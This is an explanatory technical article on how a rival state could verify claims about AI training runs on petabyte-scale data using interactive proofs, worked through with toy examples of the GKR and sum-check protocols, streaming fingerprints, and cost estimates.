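# Verifying AI training on petabytes of data: why a verifier who cannot read the data must rely on cryptographic assumptions

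## What has to be checked, and what unconditional soundness means

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside, a developer's claims about how it trained a model. Many of the methods come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science developed in the 1980s to study how a party with little computing power can check the claims of a powerful party it does not trust.

Suppose a state declares that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset by a particular procedure. A rival state wants to know whether this is true, and will not take the first state's word for any part of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask a similar question: how could the United States and China each check that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement? They assume that whoever tries to defeat the checks is a well-resourced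 state. The first state cannot hand everything over, because its data, its code and its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are worth stealing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore look for checks that keep these things confidential and still work against a state determined to hide a violation.

### Proofs and arguments

The party making the claim is the prover and the party checking it is the verifier. They exchange messages, the verifier makes random choices that the prover cannot foresee, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. A protocol is complete if the verifier always, or almost always, accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Its soundness error is a cheating prover's best chance of getting a false claim accepted.

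In a standard toy example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover says differ in colour. The verifier puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, so the soundness error is 1/2 after one round and 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, after twenty. This bound holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, because there is nothing to compute. This property is called unconditional (or statistical) soundness.

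Computational soundness is weaker because it holds only against provers that cannot solve some problem assumed to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) describe a protocol in which a prover with a fast factoring algorithm could "prove" a false statement, and nobody had shown that no such algorithm exists. They proposed keeping the word "proof" for protocols that need no assumption and calling the others "arguments". Under their definition, even a two-prover protocol was an argument if it relied on the provers being unable to communicate. Today, a proof has unconditional soundness and an argument has computational soundness, so a protocol with several isolated provers can be a proof. The phrase "proof of training", meaning a cryptographic demonstration that a model resulted from a stated procedure on committed data, is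 unfortunately used for both proofs and arguments.

Most of the proofs that matter for large computations work over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The integers 0 to 6 form one if every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 7. In this field 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Fields are useful because two different polynomials over a field rarely agree. The lines 2x + 1 and 5x + 3 meet only at x = 4 in the field of seven elements, so a verifier who compares them at a random x misses the difference with probability 1/7. In a field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements that probability is below 10⁻³⁸, and the prover cannot change it by computing more, provided it fixed its line before it learned x.

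A commitment can meet that proviso. It is a message that fixes a value now so that the committer can reveal it, or let someone test it, later. Suppose the first state wants to fix its list of data sources without showing it. It appends a long random string to the list, applies a hash function (a public function that turns an input of any length into a short string) and publishes the output. Later it reveals the list and the random string, and the rival recomputes the hash. The commitment is binding if the first state cannot find a different list that fits the published hash, and hiding if the rival learns nothing about the list before the reveal. Without the random string, the rival could hash a few thousand plausible lists and look for a match.

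No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. If even an all-powerful receiver can learn nothing from the message, then the message must fit at least two values, and an all-powerful committer can find an opening for whichever it prefers. The textbook *Cryptography* tabulates the consequences for zero-knowledge protocols, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Proofs use commitments that bind unconditionally and hide computationally, while arguments use commitments that hide unconditionally and bind computationally, so the soundness of an argument depends on that computational binding.

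Arguments do have an advantage in timing. As Brassard and Crépeau point out, a cheating prover has to break the assumption while the protocol is running, whereas a curious verifier can keep the transcript and work on it indefinitely. An attack that takes months on a supercomputer would therefore break the secrecy of a proof but not the soundness of an argument. This advantage is smaller for training claims than for most others. If a state commits to its dataset on the day training begins, and its rival may ask to test the commitment at any time until the treaty lapses, the state has all those years to look for a second dataset that matches the commitment.

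Two states might want soundness that assumes nothing about the other's computing power, partly because neither can measure what the other can compute. A state may have secret machines, or mathematicians who have found an attack and not disclosed it, and its rival would see nothing unusual in the protocol's messages. With an unconditional guarantee, the verifier doesn't need to estimate any of this. The GKR protocol in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives such a guarantee for long computations, but the verifier's work still grows with the length of the input.

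A verifier might reasonably accept less than unconditional soundness. Governments already rely on computational assumptions to protect their own secrets, and breaking a well-studied hash function is probably not the easiest way to cheat on a treaty. Unconditional soundness also covers only the claim being proved, so even a flawless proof about the declared model does not rule out that the prover trained a second one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem of accounting for data centres and chips.

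### What goes into the claim

"Trained on this dataset by this procedure" is too loose to check. Training is a long chain of small updates, and step t of it has the form

wₜ = U(wₜ₋₁, bₜ, rₜ)

where wₜ₋₁ stands for the weights before the step, bₜ for the batch of data that the step uses, rₜ for any random numbers, and U for the code that computes the update. To pin down the final weights, the claim has to fix the dataset, the order in which the batches come, the starting weights, the random seeds and the code. The final weights themselves are the sixth item, since they tie the claim to a particular model.

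Each of these matters more than it may seem. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) documents two language models that a single researcher built from scratch. The documentation is unusually full and includes a digest, a short public string computed from the data, for the 804.76 billion tokens of pretraining text. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads.) The tokens came in three phases: 554.8 billion of general web text, books, articles and code, then 209.7 billion weighted towards mathematics and science, then 40.2 billion of curated technical material. Training on the same tokens in a different order, with the same code, would have produced different weights.

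Vollmer's configuration file named AdaMuon as the optimizer, the rule for turning errors into weight updates, but the training program never read that line. It ran a different optimizer, and because of a mismatch in names it trained every attention matrix with a third one, AdamW, throughout pretraining. The loss curve, the usual record of progress, looked normal, and Vollmer found the error only by auditing the program and two saved checkpoints. An honest developer would have declared a false procedure here, so a claim has to cover the code that ran and not a description of it. The final weights need similar care because Vollmer removed a memory table of 1.77 billion parameters from the larger model before release, so the published weights are not quite the ones that pretraining produced.

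A training program's random choices depend on seeds. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) removed the prompt from a random tenth of the examples used to train its image and video generators, and anyone who repeats the run has to remove it from the same tenth. The project also stored its data as latents, which are compressed encodings that a separate neural network, the encoder, computes from the pixels. Anyone making a claim about such a dataset has to specify whether it covers the latents or the raw video. If it covers the raw video, the encoder becomes part of the code.

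Even with all six items fixed, two runs can differ, because computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) comes out as 1. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, often in whatever order they arrive, so the last digits vary from run to run and the differences can grow. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which presents a pair of large Chinese language models, describes low-level routines that add in a fixed order by giving each processor its own buffer and then summing the buffers in a set sequence. It reports bit-for-bit reproducible results with little loss of speed. Without such measures, a developer can claim only that the final weights are close to what the procedure yields. The verifier then has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheat could hide changes smaller than that.

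Some of what a rival wants to know concerns only the data, such as whether the dataset is below an agreed size or contains anything from a banned source. Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between verifying that a model "was generated as claimed" and verifying that declared models, data and code have the required properties. Vollmer's check for leaked test questions also concerns only the data. It compared each file with the evaluation benchmarks and looked for shared runs of thirteen consecutive items. A check like this needs only one pass over the data.

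Claims about the training computation involve far more arithmetic than claims about the data. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, pretraining the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁵ operations. But a claim about the data is worth little on its own, because a prover could show the verifier a clean dataset and train on another. Only a claim about the training computation connects the data that the verifier examined with the model that the prover deploys.

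### How large the datasets are

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts tokens or words for language models and images for vision models, and states that the figures can be compared only within one domain. Bytes are the useful unit for a verifier.

Token counts for text are fairly easy to convert to bytes. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses 0.24 tokens per byte of prose, or about 4.2 bytes per token. The reference collection in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has 3.5 terabytes of raw text for roughly 600 billion tokens, or about 5.8 bytes per token. At either rate, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's 33 trillion training tokens come to less than a fifth of a petabyte (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or 10¹⁵ bytes). A petabyte of text would be roughly 170 to 240 trillion tokens.

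*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Common Crawl Foundation's monthly crawl of the raw web, which holds 2.14 billion pages and takes up 360 TiB uncompressed, or about 0.4 petabytes. Three crawls of that size exceed a petabyte. Most of this data is not prose, since the full archive takes up 84.78 TiB compressed and the extracted text only 5.84 TiB.

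Video datasets are larger still. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 80 million videos totalling 13.5 million hours. The collection exceeds a petabyte if its average bitrate is above 0.17 megabits per second, and video at its median resolution of 720p normally needs several times that. But the captioned clips used to train the paper's video models total only 168,000 hours, or about 76 terabytes at one megabit per second, so a petabyte collection does not imply a petabyte training set. Some training sets probably do reach a petabyte. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes training on 26 billion images and videos, including close to 10 million hours of video. These 26 billion items total a petabyte if they average 38 kilobytes each. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports infrastructure for petabyte-scale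 processing of more than 200 million raw videos.

| Data | Reported size | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6 pretraining text (Vollmer) | 804.76 billion tokens | 1.6 TB at two bytes per token |
| Larger DeepSeek-V4 model, pretraining text (*DeepSeek-V4*) | 33 trillion tokens | 0.14 to 0.19 PB as text |
| One monthly web crawl (Paris and colleagues) | 2.14 billion pages | 0.4 PB uncompressed |
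| Full LAION-BVD collection (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 13.5 million hours of video | about 6 PB at 1 Mbit/s |
| Xray-Visual training videos (*Xray-Visual Models*) | close to 10 million hours of video | about 4.5 PB at 1 Mbit/s |

One petabyte is a convenient running example. It is several times larger than the text corpora and smaller than the big video datasets. It contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ eight-byte words.

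### How the verifier gets at the data

The conclusions a verifier can draw about that petabyte depend on its access to the data. A verifier with full access reads all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ words at least once, perhaps on a guarded machine inside the prover's data centre. It takes away only a fingerprint, a short value that it computes from the data and keeps secret.

A verifier with partial access reads the data at randomly chosen places. A sample of a million words covers only one word in 125 million.

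The verifier might also question several holders of the data, at sites that cannot communicate with one another during questioning, and compare their answers.

The verifier may instead hold only a digest of the data. The prover will usually prefer this arrangement because it doesn't have to share any of the data itself. The verifier has little to store, because the digest of the whole petabyte is 32 bytes with the common hash function SHA-256. Anything else the verifier learns about the data has to come from the prover.

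## How the GKR protocol comes down to one check on the input

A rival state could check a training claim by repeating the training, but that takes about 10²⁵ operations, more than most verifiers can spare. The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, lets the verifier avoid nearly all of that work while keeping unconditional soundness. The prover and verifier start with a claim about the output and replace it with claims about earlier and earlier stages of the computation, until only a claim about the input remains. That claim is about a single number that depends on every byte of the data.

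### Layered circuits

GKR applies to computations written as a layered circuit over a finite field. The bottom layer holds the inputs, each gate above it adds or multiplies two values from the layer directly below, and the top layer holds the output. The circuit's size S is its number of gates, and its depth d is its number of layers of gates. For a training claim, the input would be the dataset in its batch order, the starting weights and the random seeds, and the output would be the final weights.

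A toy circuit illustrates the method. Its data are the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The first layer of gates squares each number, the second adds the squares in pairs to get 10 and 20, and the third adds those to get 30.

Suppose the prover claims a false output. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a set of lecture notes, begins with a simple way to catch this. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they combine to the claimed output. If they do, at least one of them is false. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the two values that feed it, and continues down to the data, which it can look up. The prover can make just one of the two values false each time, so the verifier has to pick the false one at every layer. In a circuit of depth d, it catches the lie with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is about one in a million at depth 20.

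This method fails because a false value at one gate leaves the other gates untouched. GKR instead encodes each layer so that one wrong value changes the encoding almost everywhere.

### The multilinear extension

Label the four data entries 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that the entry 4, for example, sits at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The multilinear extension of the data is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that agrees with the data at these four points:

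f(x₁, x₂) = 3(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 1(1 − x₁)x₂ + 4x₁(1 − x₂) + 2x₁x₂

Each product of brackets equals 1 at its own label and 0 at the other three. The polynomial multiplies out to 3 + x₁ − 2x₂. The variables can also take values other than 0 and 1. At (5, 7), for example, the polynomial equals 3 + 5 − 14 = −6, which is 91 modulo 97.

If the last entry is 3 instead of 2, the polynomial gains a term x₁x₂. Its value at (5, 7) rises by 35, to 126, which is 29 modulo 97. The old and new polynomials agree only where x₁ or x₂ is zero, which is 193 of the 9,409 points, or about 2%. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different multilinear polynomials in m variables agree at a random point with probability at most m/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Here the bound is 2/97, or 194 of the 9,409 points.

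The petabyte from the running example has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ words, so its labels need 47 bits and its extension has 47 variables. In the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements, two petabytes that differ in a single bit have the same extension value at a random point with probability below 3 × 10⁻³⁷. But every word contributes to that value, and computing it takes O(n) time, proportional to the number n of data entries (Thaler, 2017, *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*).

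Goldwasser and colleagues use a more general encoding, the low-degree extension, in which each coordinate of a label can take more than two values and the polynomial has a correspondingly higher degree. The multilinear extension is the simplest case, and Thaler uses it throughout the protocol.

### Sum-check, round by round

GKR's main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a prover prove what a polynomial sums to over all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1, without the verifier adding up the terms. The toy output, f(0,0)² + f(0,1)² + f(1,0)² + f(1,1)², is such a sum.

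In the first round, the prover sums over x₂ only and leaves x₁ as an unknown X. This gives the polynomial f(X,0)² + f(X,1)² = 2X² + 8X + 10, and the prover sends its coefficients. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 20, add up to the claimed total of 30. The verifier then draws a random field element, say 5, and sends it to the prover. The claim that the total is 30 becomes the claim that f(5,0)² + f(5,1)² equals the value at 5 of the polynomial the prover sent, which is 100, or 3 modulo 97.

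The second round handles x₂ the same way. The prover sends f(5,X)², and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, then draws another random element, say 7. The only remaining claim is that f(5,7)² equals 36. The verifier can check this by computing f(5,7) from the data, which gives 91, and 91² is 36 modulo 97.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 35 and supports this by running the same protocol on altered data whose last entry is 3.

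| Step | Honest prover, data (3, 1, 4, 2) | Lying prover, data (3, 1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 30 | 35 |
| First polynomial | 2X² + 8X + 10 | 5X² + 10X + 10 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 25 = 35 |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 3 | 88 |
| Second polynomial | 4X² − 32X + 64 | 9X² + 48X + 64 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 64 + 36 = 3 | 64 + 24 = 88 |
| Its value at the challenge 7 | 36 | 65 |
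| Resulting claim about f(5, 7) | 91 | 29 |

The lying prover passes both rounds and fails only at the end. There it must claim that the extension of the data equals 29 at (5, 7), but the verifier computes 91.

The prover's first polynomial differs from the true one by 3X² + 2X, which is zero modulo 97 at X = 0 and X = 64. If the verifier had drawn 64, both polynomials would have given 81, and the prover could have sent the true polynomials from then on and been accepted. The prover has to send each polynomial before it sees the challenge because otherwise it could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point.

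A nonzero polynomial of degree k in one variable has at most k roots, so it vanishes at a random field element with probability at most k/|F|. Suppose the claim at the start of a round is false. The verifier would reject the true polynomial for that round, because it adds up to the true total, so the prover has to send a different one. The difference between the two is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k. Unless the random challenge is one of its roots, the next round also starts with a false claim. With m variables there are m rounds, so the soundness error, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, is at most mk/|F|. In the toy example this bound is 4/97, or about 4%. In the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements it would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁸.

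The bound is unconditional, because no amount of computing gives a polynomial of degree two a third root.

### From one layer to the next

The toy total happens to be a simple sum over the data. Most computations are not, and GKR handles them by writing each layer as a sum over the layer below it. Number the layers from 0 at the output to d at the input, and let Wᵢ be the multilinear extension of the gate values in layer i. Thaler's version uses the formula

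Wᵢ(z) = Σ over b, c of [ Aᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + Mᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c) ]

where b and c run over all gate labels in layer i + 1. The polynomials Aᵢ and Mᵢ describe the wiring. When z, b and c are all gate labels, Aᵢ is 1 if gate z adds gates b and c and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ does the same for multiplication. So for a given gate only one term of the sum survives, the one that computes its value. Both sides are multilinear in z, and since the extension is unique, they agree at every other point as well.

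The protocol now runs as follows.

1. The prover states the output. The verifier turns this into a claim about the value of W₀ at one point.
2. The parties run sum-check on the formula for that layer. If gate labels in the next layer have s bits, b and c together have 2s variables, so there are 2s rounds. The summed polynomial has degree two in each variable, and the prover sends three field elements per round.
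3. At the end of sum-check the verifier needs the bracketed expression at random points b* and c*. It works out the two wiring polynomials itself and asks the prover for Wᵢ₊₁(b*) and Wᵢ₊₁(c*).
4. The verifier checks that these two values fit the last sum-check claim. It then merges the two claims about layer i + 1 into one, and the parties return to step 2 for that layer.

Step 3 depends on the circuit being regular. The verifier has no time to look at 10²⁵ gates, so it needs a short rule that describes which gate feeds which. According to Thaler, most circuits with repeated structure have wiring polynomials that take only O(log S) time to evaluate. Training should be a favourable case, since it applies the same update repeatedly. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier evaluate the wiring before it knows the input. This takes time polynomial in S, and the verifier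 can use the result for only one run, because a prover that has seen the challenges could prepare for them.

Without the merging in step 4, the number of claims would double at every layer. To merge two claims, the verifier draws a line through b* and c*, and the prover sends a polynomial q that it claims gives the values of Wᵢ₊₁ along this line. In the toy example, suppose the prover has claimed the values 91 at (5, 7) and 3 at (2, 1). The line is (5 − 3t, 7 − 6t), and along it the extension 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ becomes q(t) = 91 + 9t. The verifier checks that q(0) is 91 and that q(1) is 100, which equals 3 modulo 97. It then draws a random t, say 10, and keeps the single claim that the extension equals q(10) = 84 at the point (72, 44). If the prover had falsely claimed 29 at (5, 7), it would need a polynomial with q(0) = 29. With two variables, q has degree at most two, so the false polynomial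 could agree with the true one at no more than two of the 97 values of t.

MIT's notes describe a different way to keep the number of claims from doubling. The verifier runs two sum-checks at once with the same random challenges, so two claims about one layer lead to only two claims about the next. The verifier ends with two claims about the input instead of one.

The errors add up over the layers. In Thaler's version, each layer contributes at most 4s/|F| from sum-check (2s rounds at degree two) and s/|F| from merging, since q has degree at most s. The total over d layers is at most 5sd/|F|, plus a small term for the first step if there are many outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues get 7mdδ/|F| for their more general encoding, where m is the number of coordinates in a gate label and δ bounds the degree of the wiring polynomials in each variable. Both bounds grow in proportion to the depth,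 whereas the guessing method lost a factor of two at every layer. With 50-bit labels and ten billion layers, 5sd/|F| is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ in the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements.

### The final input check

After the last layer of gates, the verifier is left with the claim that W_d(r) = v, where r is a random point. Layer d is the input, so W_d is the multilinear extension of the data. In the final input check, the verifier computes W_d(r) from the data and compares it with v.

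If the prover lied about the output (the final weights), then v is almost certainly false. At every sum-check round and every merging step, a false claim leads to another false claim unless the challenge hits a root, and the probability that any challenge in the protocol does so is at most 5sd/|F|. Anyone with the data can therefore expose the lie by checking the single number v.

None of the earlier checks involve the data. They compare the prover's messages only with one another and with the wiring of the circuit. A verifier that skips the final input check therefore learns nothing about the output for the declared data. In the toy example, it would accept 35 as well as 30, because the right-hand column of the table is an honest run on the data (3, 1, 4, 3). It would also accept any other total, because every number modulo 97 is a sum of four squares and the prover can always find four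 entries that fit. A state could therefore run the protocol honestly on a dataset that includes a banned source and present the result as a claim about the declared dataset.

The prover does not need a consistent set of false data. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), from the same course, gives an example modulo 7 with the polynomial x₁ + x₂. In the second round the prover should send 5 + X but sends 4X instead. This passes the verifier's check because the values of 4X at 0 and 1 also add up to 4, the number the verifier expects. The verifier detects the error only when it evaluates x₁ + x₂ at the random point (5, 3) and gets 1, while the prover's polynomial gives 5.

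### What the theorem promises

Goldwasser and colleagues state their main result, Theorem 1.1, for yes-or-no questions about an input of length n. The question must be one that Boolean circuits of size S and depth d can answer, and a machine with only O(log S) memory must be able to write those circuits out. (This is the formal version of the requirement that the wiring follow a short rule.) Every such question has an interactive proof with these properties:

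- The prover runs in time poly(S), meaning some fixed polynomial in S.
- The verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S) and uses O(log S) memory.
- If the verifier has oracle access to the low-degree extension of the input, its running time is only poly(d, log S).
- The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and the soundness error is 1/2.
- The verifier sends nothing but its random coins, and the messages in both directions come to d · polylog(S) bits, where polylog(S) is a polynomial in log S.

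The soundness error of 1/2 is only a convention, since repetition shrinks it just as it did with the two balls.

Oracle access lets the verifier name a point and receive the correct value of the extension there in one step. This removes the factor n from the verifier's running time. The verifier needs only one such value, at a uniformly random point determined by its own coins. Without oracle access, then, the final input check is the only part of the verifier's work that takes time proportional to the length of the data.

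The theorem assumes an oracle but does not provide one. If the prover answers the query and the verifier does not test the answer, the verifier might as well skip the check. Without an oracle, the verifier can evaluate the extension itself in one streaming pass over the data. It can also have the prover commit to the extension beforehand, which gives up unconditional soundness, or read a small part of the data and accept a weaker conclusion.

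### Why depth matters for training

Depth appears in every bound in the theorem except those on the prover's time and the verifier's memory. In the original version, the verifier's time includes n multiplied by a polynomial in d. Thaler's version reduces this to O(n + d log S) if the wiring is easy to evaluate, and the parties exchange O(d log S) field elements. A shallow computation therefore takes little work to verify, even if it is enormous. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a very efficient proof for computations with low parallel time, meaning those that would finish quickly with enough processors.

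Training gives a deep circuit because the optimizer steps have to follow one another, although a developer can spread each step over thousands of chips. Checking one batch against a million fixed models would be a wide, shallow circuit, but updating one model a million times gives a deep one because each update starts from the result of the last.

This rough estimate of the circuit's size and depth uses a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the figure for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and counts one gate per operation. The estimate assumes a million optimizer steps, about 100 passes through a network layer in each step (forwards and backwards through 50 layers), and 100 layers of gates per pass. These last three numbers are guesses, and the true depth could easily be ten times higher or lower.

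| Quantity | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Depth of one optimizer step | 10⁴ layers of gates |
| Depth of the whole run | 10¹⁰ layers of gates |
| Average width | 10¹⁵ gates, so 50-bit labels |
| Messages from the prover | about 350 field elements per layer, 56 terabytes in all |
| Rounds of interaction | about 10¹² |
| Verifier's reading for the final input check | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ words for one petabyte |

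The 56 terabytes are manageable. They amount to about 3.5 × 10¹² field elements, far fewer than the words in a petabyte, so the final input check would still be most of the verifier's arithmetic. The rounds are a bigger obstacle because they must happen in order. At one millisecond per round, a trillion rounds take more than thirty years. At one microsecond, with the verifier's machine next to the prover's, they take about twelve days. The prover could avoid the wait by computing the challenges itself with a hash function (the Fiat–Shamir transform), but the soundness would then be computational.

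The parties can also reduce the depth of the computation by adding input. If the prover hands over the weights after every step, the run splits into a million separate claims, each only 10⁴ layers deep, which the parties can check in parallel. But the intermediate weights then become inputs, and the verifier needs their extensions too. For a model with 10¹² parameters, these weights add up to 10¹⁸ numbers, 8,000 times the number of words in the petabyte. Handing over the weights once every thousand steps is a better compromise. Each claim is then 10⁷ layers deep, the rounds take about twelve days at a millisecond each, and the extra input is 10¹⁵ numbers, eight times the dataset.

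The prover must also do a lot of computation. Thaler gives O(S³) for a straightforward prover, which would be 10⁷⁵ operations for this run. He credits Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler with a method that needs only O(S log S), but even that is roughly eighty times as many operations as the training itself, and they are operations in a large finite field, which graphics chips are not designed for.

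### Versions for floating-point arithmetic

The GKR protocol requires exact arithmetic in a finite field, but developers train models in floating point, which rounds after every operation. The circuit can include the rounding, which requires many more gates and a deeper circuit. Two recent papers instead change the protocol to tolerate small errors.

Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, a paper from the EUROCRYPT 2026 cryptography conference, prove claims that a sum is approximately equal to a stated value. The verifier performs the usual checks but accepts a small mismatch, up to a tolerance δ in the first round and less in later ones. Its guarantee concerns claims that are wrong by more than some larger amount Δ. Over the complex numbers, for a polynomial in m variables with degree at most k in each, the soundness error is at most

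mk/N + 2ᵐ · ((m + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where N is the number of possible challenges and c is roughly 2k. The first term is the one from ordinary sum-check.

The second term reflects an attack that exact arithmetic in a finite field rules out. With real or complex numbers, a false polynomial can be close to the true one at the challenge without being equal to it, so a cheating prover can make its error a little smaller in every round until it falls below the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues bound how fast the error can shrink, and they also construct a prover that nearly reaches their bound on the probability of a lucky challenge in a single round. For the inner product of two vectors with 2³⁰ entries each, a soundness error of 1/2 requires Δ to be 2¹¹¹ times δ, so the parties need about 111 extra bits of precision. For a soundness error of 2⁻³⁰, they need 227.

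Bitan and colleagues left the extension to GKR open. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) supplied it. The protocol proves that a claimed output y is close to C(x), the output that the circuit C would give on input x in exact complex arithmetic. If y is within Δ₀ of C(x), the verifier always accepts the honest prover. If y is off by more than a larger amount Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, however much computing power the prover has. The protocol guarantees nothing for errors between Δ₀ and Δ.

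Das and colleagues replace the rule that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots with a bound on how often the polynomial can be small. At a random one of N equally spaced points on the unit circle, its absolute value falls below a fraction α of its maximum on the circle with probability at most D(α^(1/D) + 1/N). The bound holds only on the circle, but GKR usually merges claims about two points by using the line through them, which passes through the circle's interior. They therefore keep both points and combine the two claimed values a and b into a + λb, where λ is a random point on the circle. The prover has to fix a and b before it sees λ, so it cannot arrange for their errors to cancel.

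Depth is again the weak point for training. An error may shrink at every round without being caught, so the verifier's tolerance at the input has to be far smaller than the output error it is meant to detect. The precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the depth. Under the estimate above, that means millions of bits per number for one optimizer step and trillions for the whole run. Much less may be enough in practice, but nobody has proved it.

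An honest developer's claim could also fall outside Δ₀. The thresholds are defined relative to the exact output, and rounding errors in a long training run can grow until the real weights are far from those that exact arithmetic would have produced. Applying the protocol to short stretches of training would reduce this problem, but would again add the intermediate weights to the input.

The verifier's running time also depends on the size of the data when the arithmetic is approximate. For circuits with regular wiring and a constant soundness error, the verifier of Das and colleagues runs in time (n + 1) · poly(L, log S, b), where L is the depth and b bounds the length of the numbers in bits. The factor n + 1 comes from evaluating the extension of the input, which the verifier must still do itself, at two points instead of one.

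## Letting the verifier read the whole dataset once

GKR's final input check depends on the whole dataset, but the verifier can do the computation in advance. It secretly picks the random point r before reading the data, computes the extension's value at r as the data stream past, and keeps that value instead of the data.

Protocols that work this way are called streaming interactive proofs. Cormode, Thaler and Yi designed them for customers of cloud storage (*Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, 2011). A customer uploads its data piece by piece, without ever storing all of it, and later wants to check the provider's answers to questions about it. The prover and the verifier see the same stream, but only the prover needs room to store it. Soundness is unconditional, as in ordinary GKR.

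### Updating the value word by word

For a fixed point r, the extension's value is a weighted sum of the data words. The weight χᵢ(r) of the word with label i is a product with one factor per label bit: rⱼ if bit j is 1, and 1 − rⱼ if it is 0. The verifier starts with F = 0 and updates F for each word aᵢ that arrives:

F ← F + aᵢ · χᵢ(r)

With the toy data (3, 1, 4, 2), the point (5, 7) and arithmetic modulo 97, this gives:

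| Word | Label | Weight | F after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 00 | (−4) · (−6) = 24 | 72 |
| 1 | 01 | (−4) · 7 = −28 | 44 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 · (−6) = −30 | −76 = 21 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 · 7 = 35 | 91 |

The result is 91, the value the verifier used earlier to catch the lying prover. The verifier can now forget the four numbers and still catch the same lie.

The verifier's fingerprint is the secret point r and the final value of F. For one petabyte, the extension has 47 variables, so the fingerprint is 48 field elements, or 768 bytes in a 128-bit field. A different dataset matches it with probability at most 47/2¹²⁸, about 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷, provided the prover chose that dataset without knowing r.

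Since F is a plain sum, the words can arrive in any order, and a correction to an earlier word is just another update. Several machines can each read part of the data and add up their totals, but each must know the secret point.

In GKR the final point depends on the challenges that the verifier draws for the last layer, so the verifier has to draw these, or at least the point, before the data arrive. Drawing them early does not weaken soundness, because the challenges never depend on the prover's messages and a prover that has not seen them cannot tell when they were drawn. Das and colleagues prove this for their approximate version of GKR, where a verifier can draw all its challenges in a private preparatory phase.

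### What a petabyte costs

The verifier was already fast in early implementations. In 2011, Cormode, Thaler and Yi's verifier processed about 21 million updates per second on one core of an AMD Opteron processor. It used less than a kilobyte of memory even on gigabytes of data, and afterwards checked the proof in less than a millisecond. Their main test problem was the sum of squares from the toy example. When they altered the prover's messages or computed the proof from a slightly different stream, the verifier rejected every time.

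Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler then implemented GKR itself with a streaming verifier in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011). Their verifier handled close to 30 million updates per second and spent nearly all of its time on the pass over the data. The prover processed only about 30,000 gates per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ gates would take ten trillion core-years, so using GKR on training would require far faster provers.

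At 21 million words per second, one core from 2011 would need 69 days to fingerprint a petabyte. Both implementations used a field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, which is too small to give every eight-byte word its own element. The words 0 and 2⁶¹ − 1, for example, would count as equal, so a prover could swap one for the other unnoticed. A 128-bit field avoids this but makes each multiplication slower.

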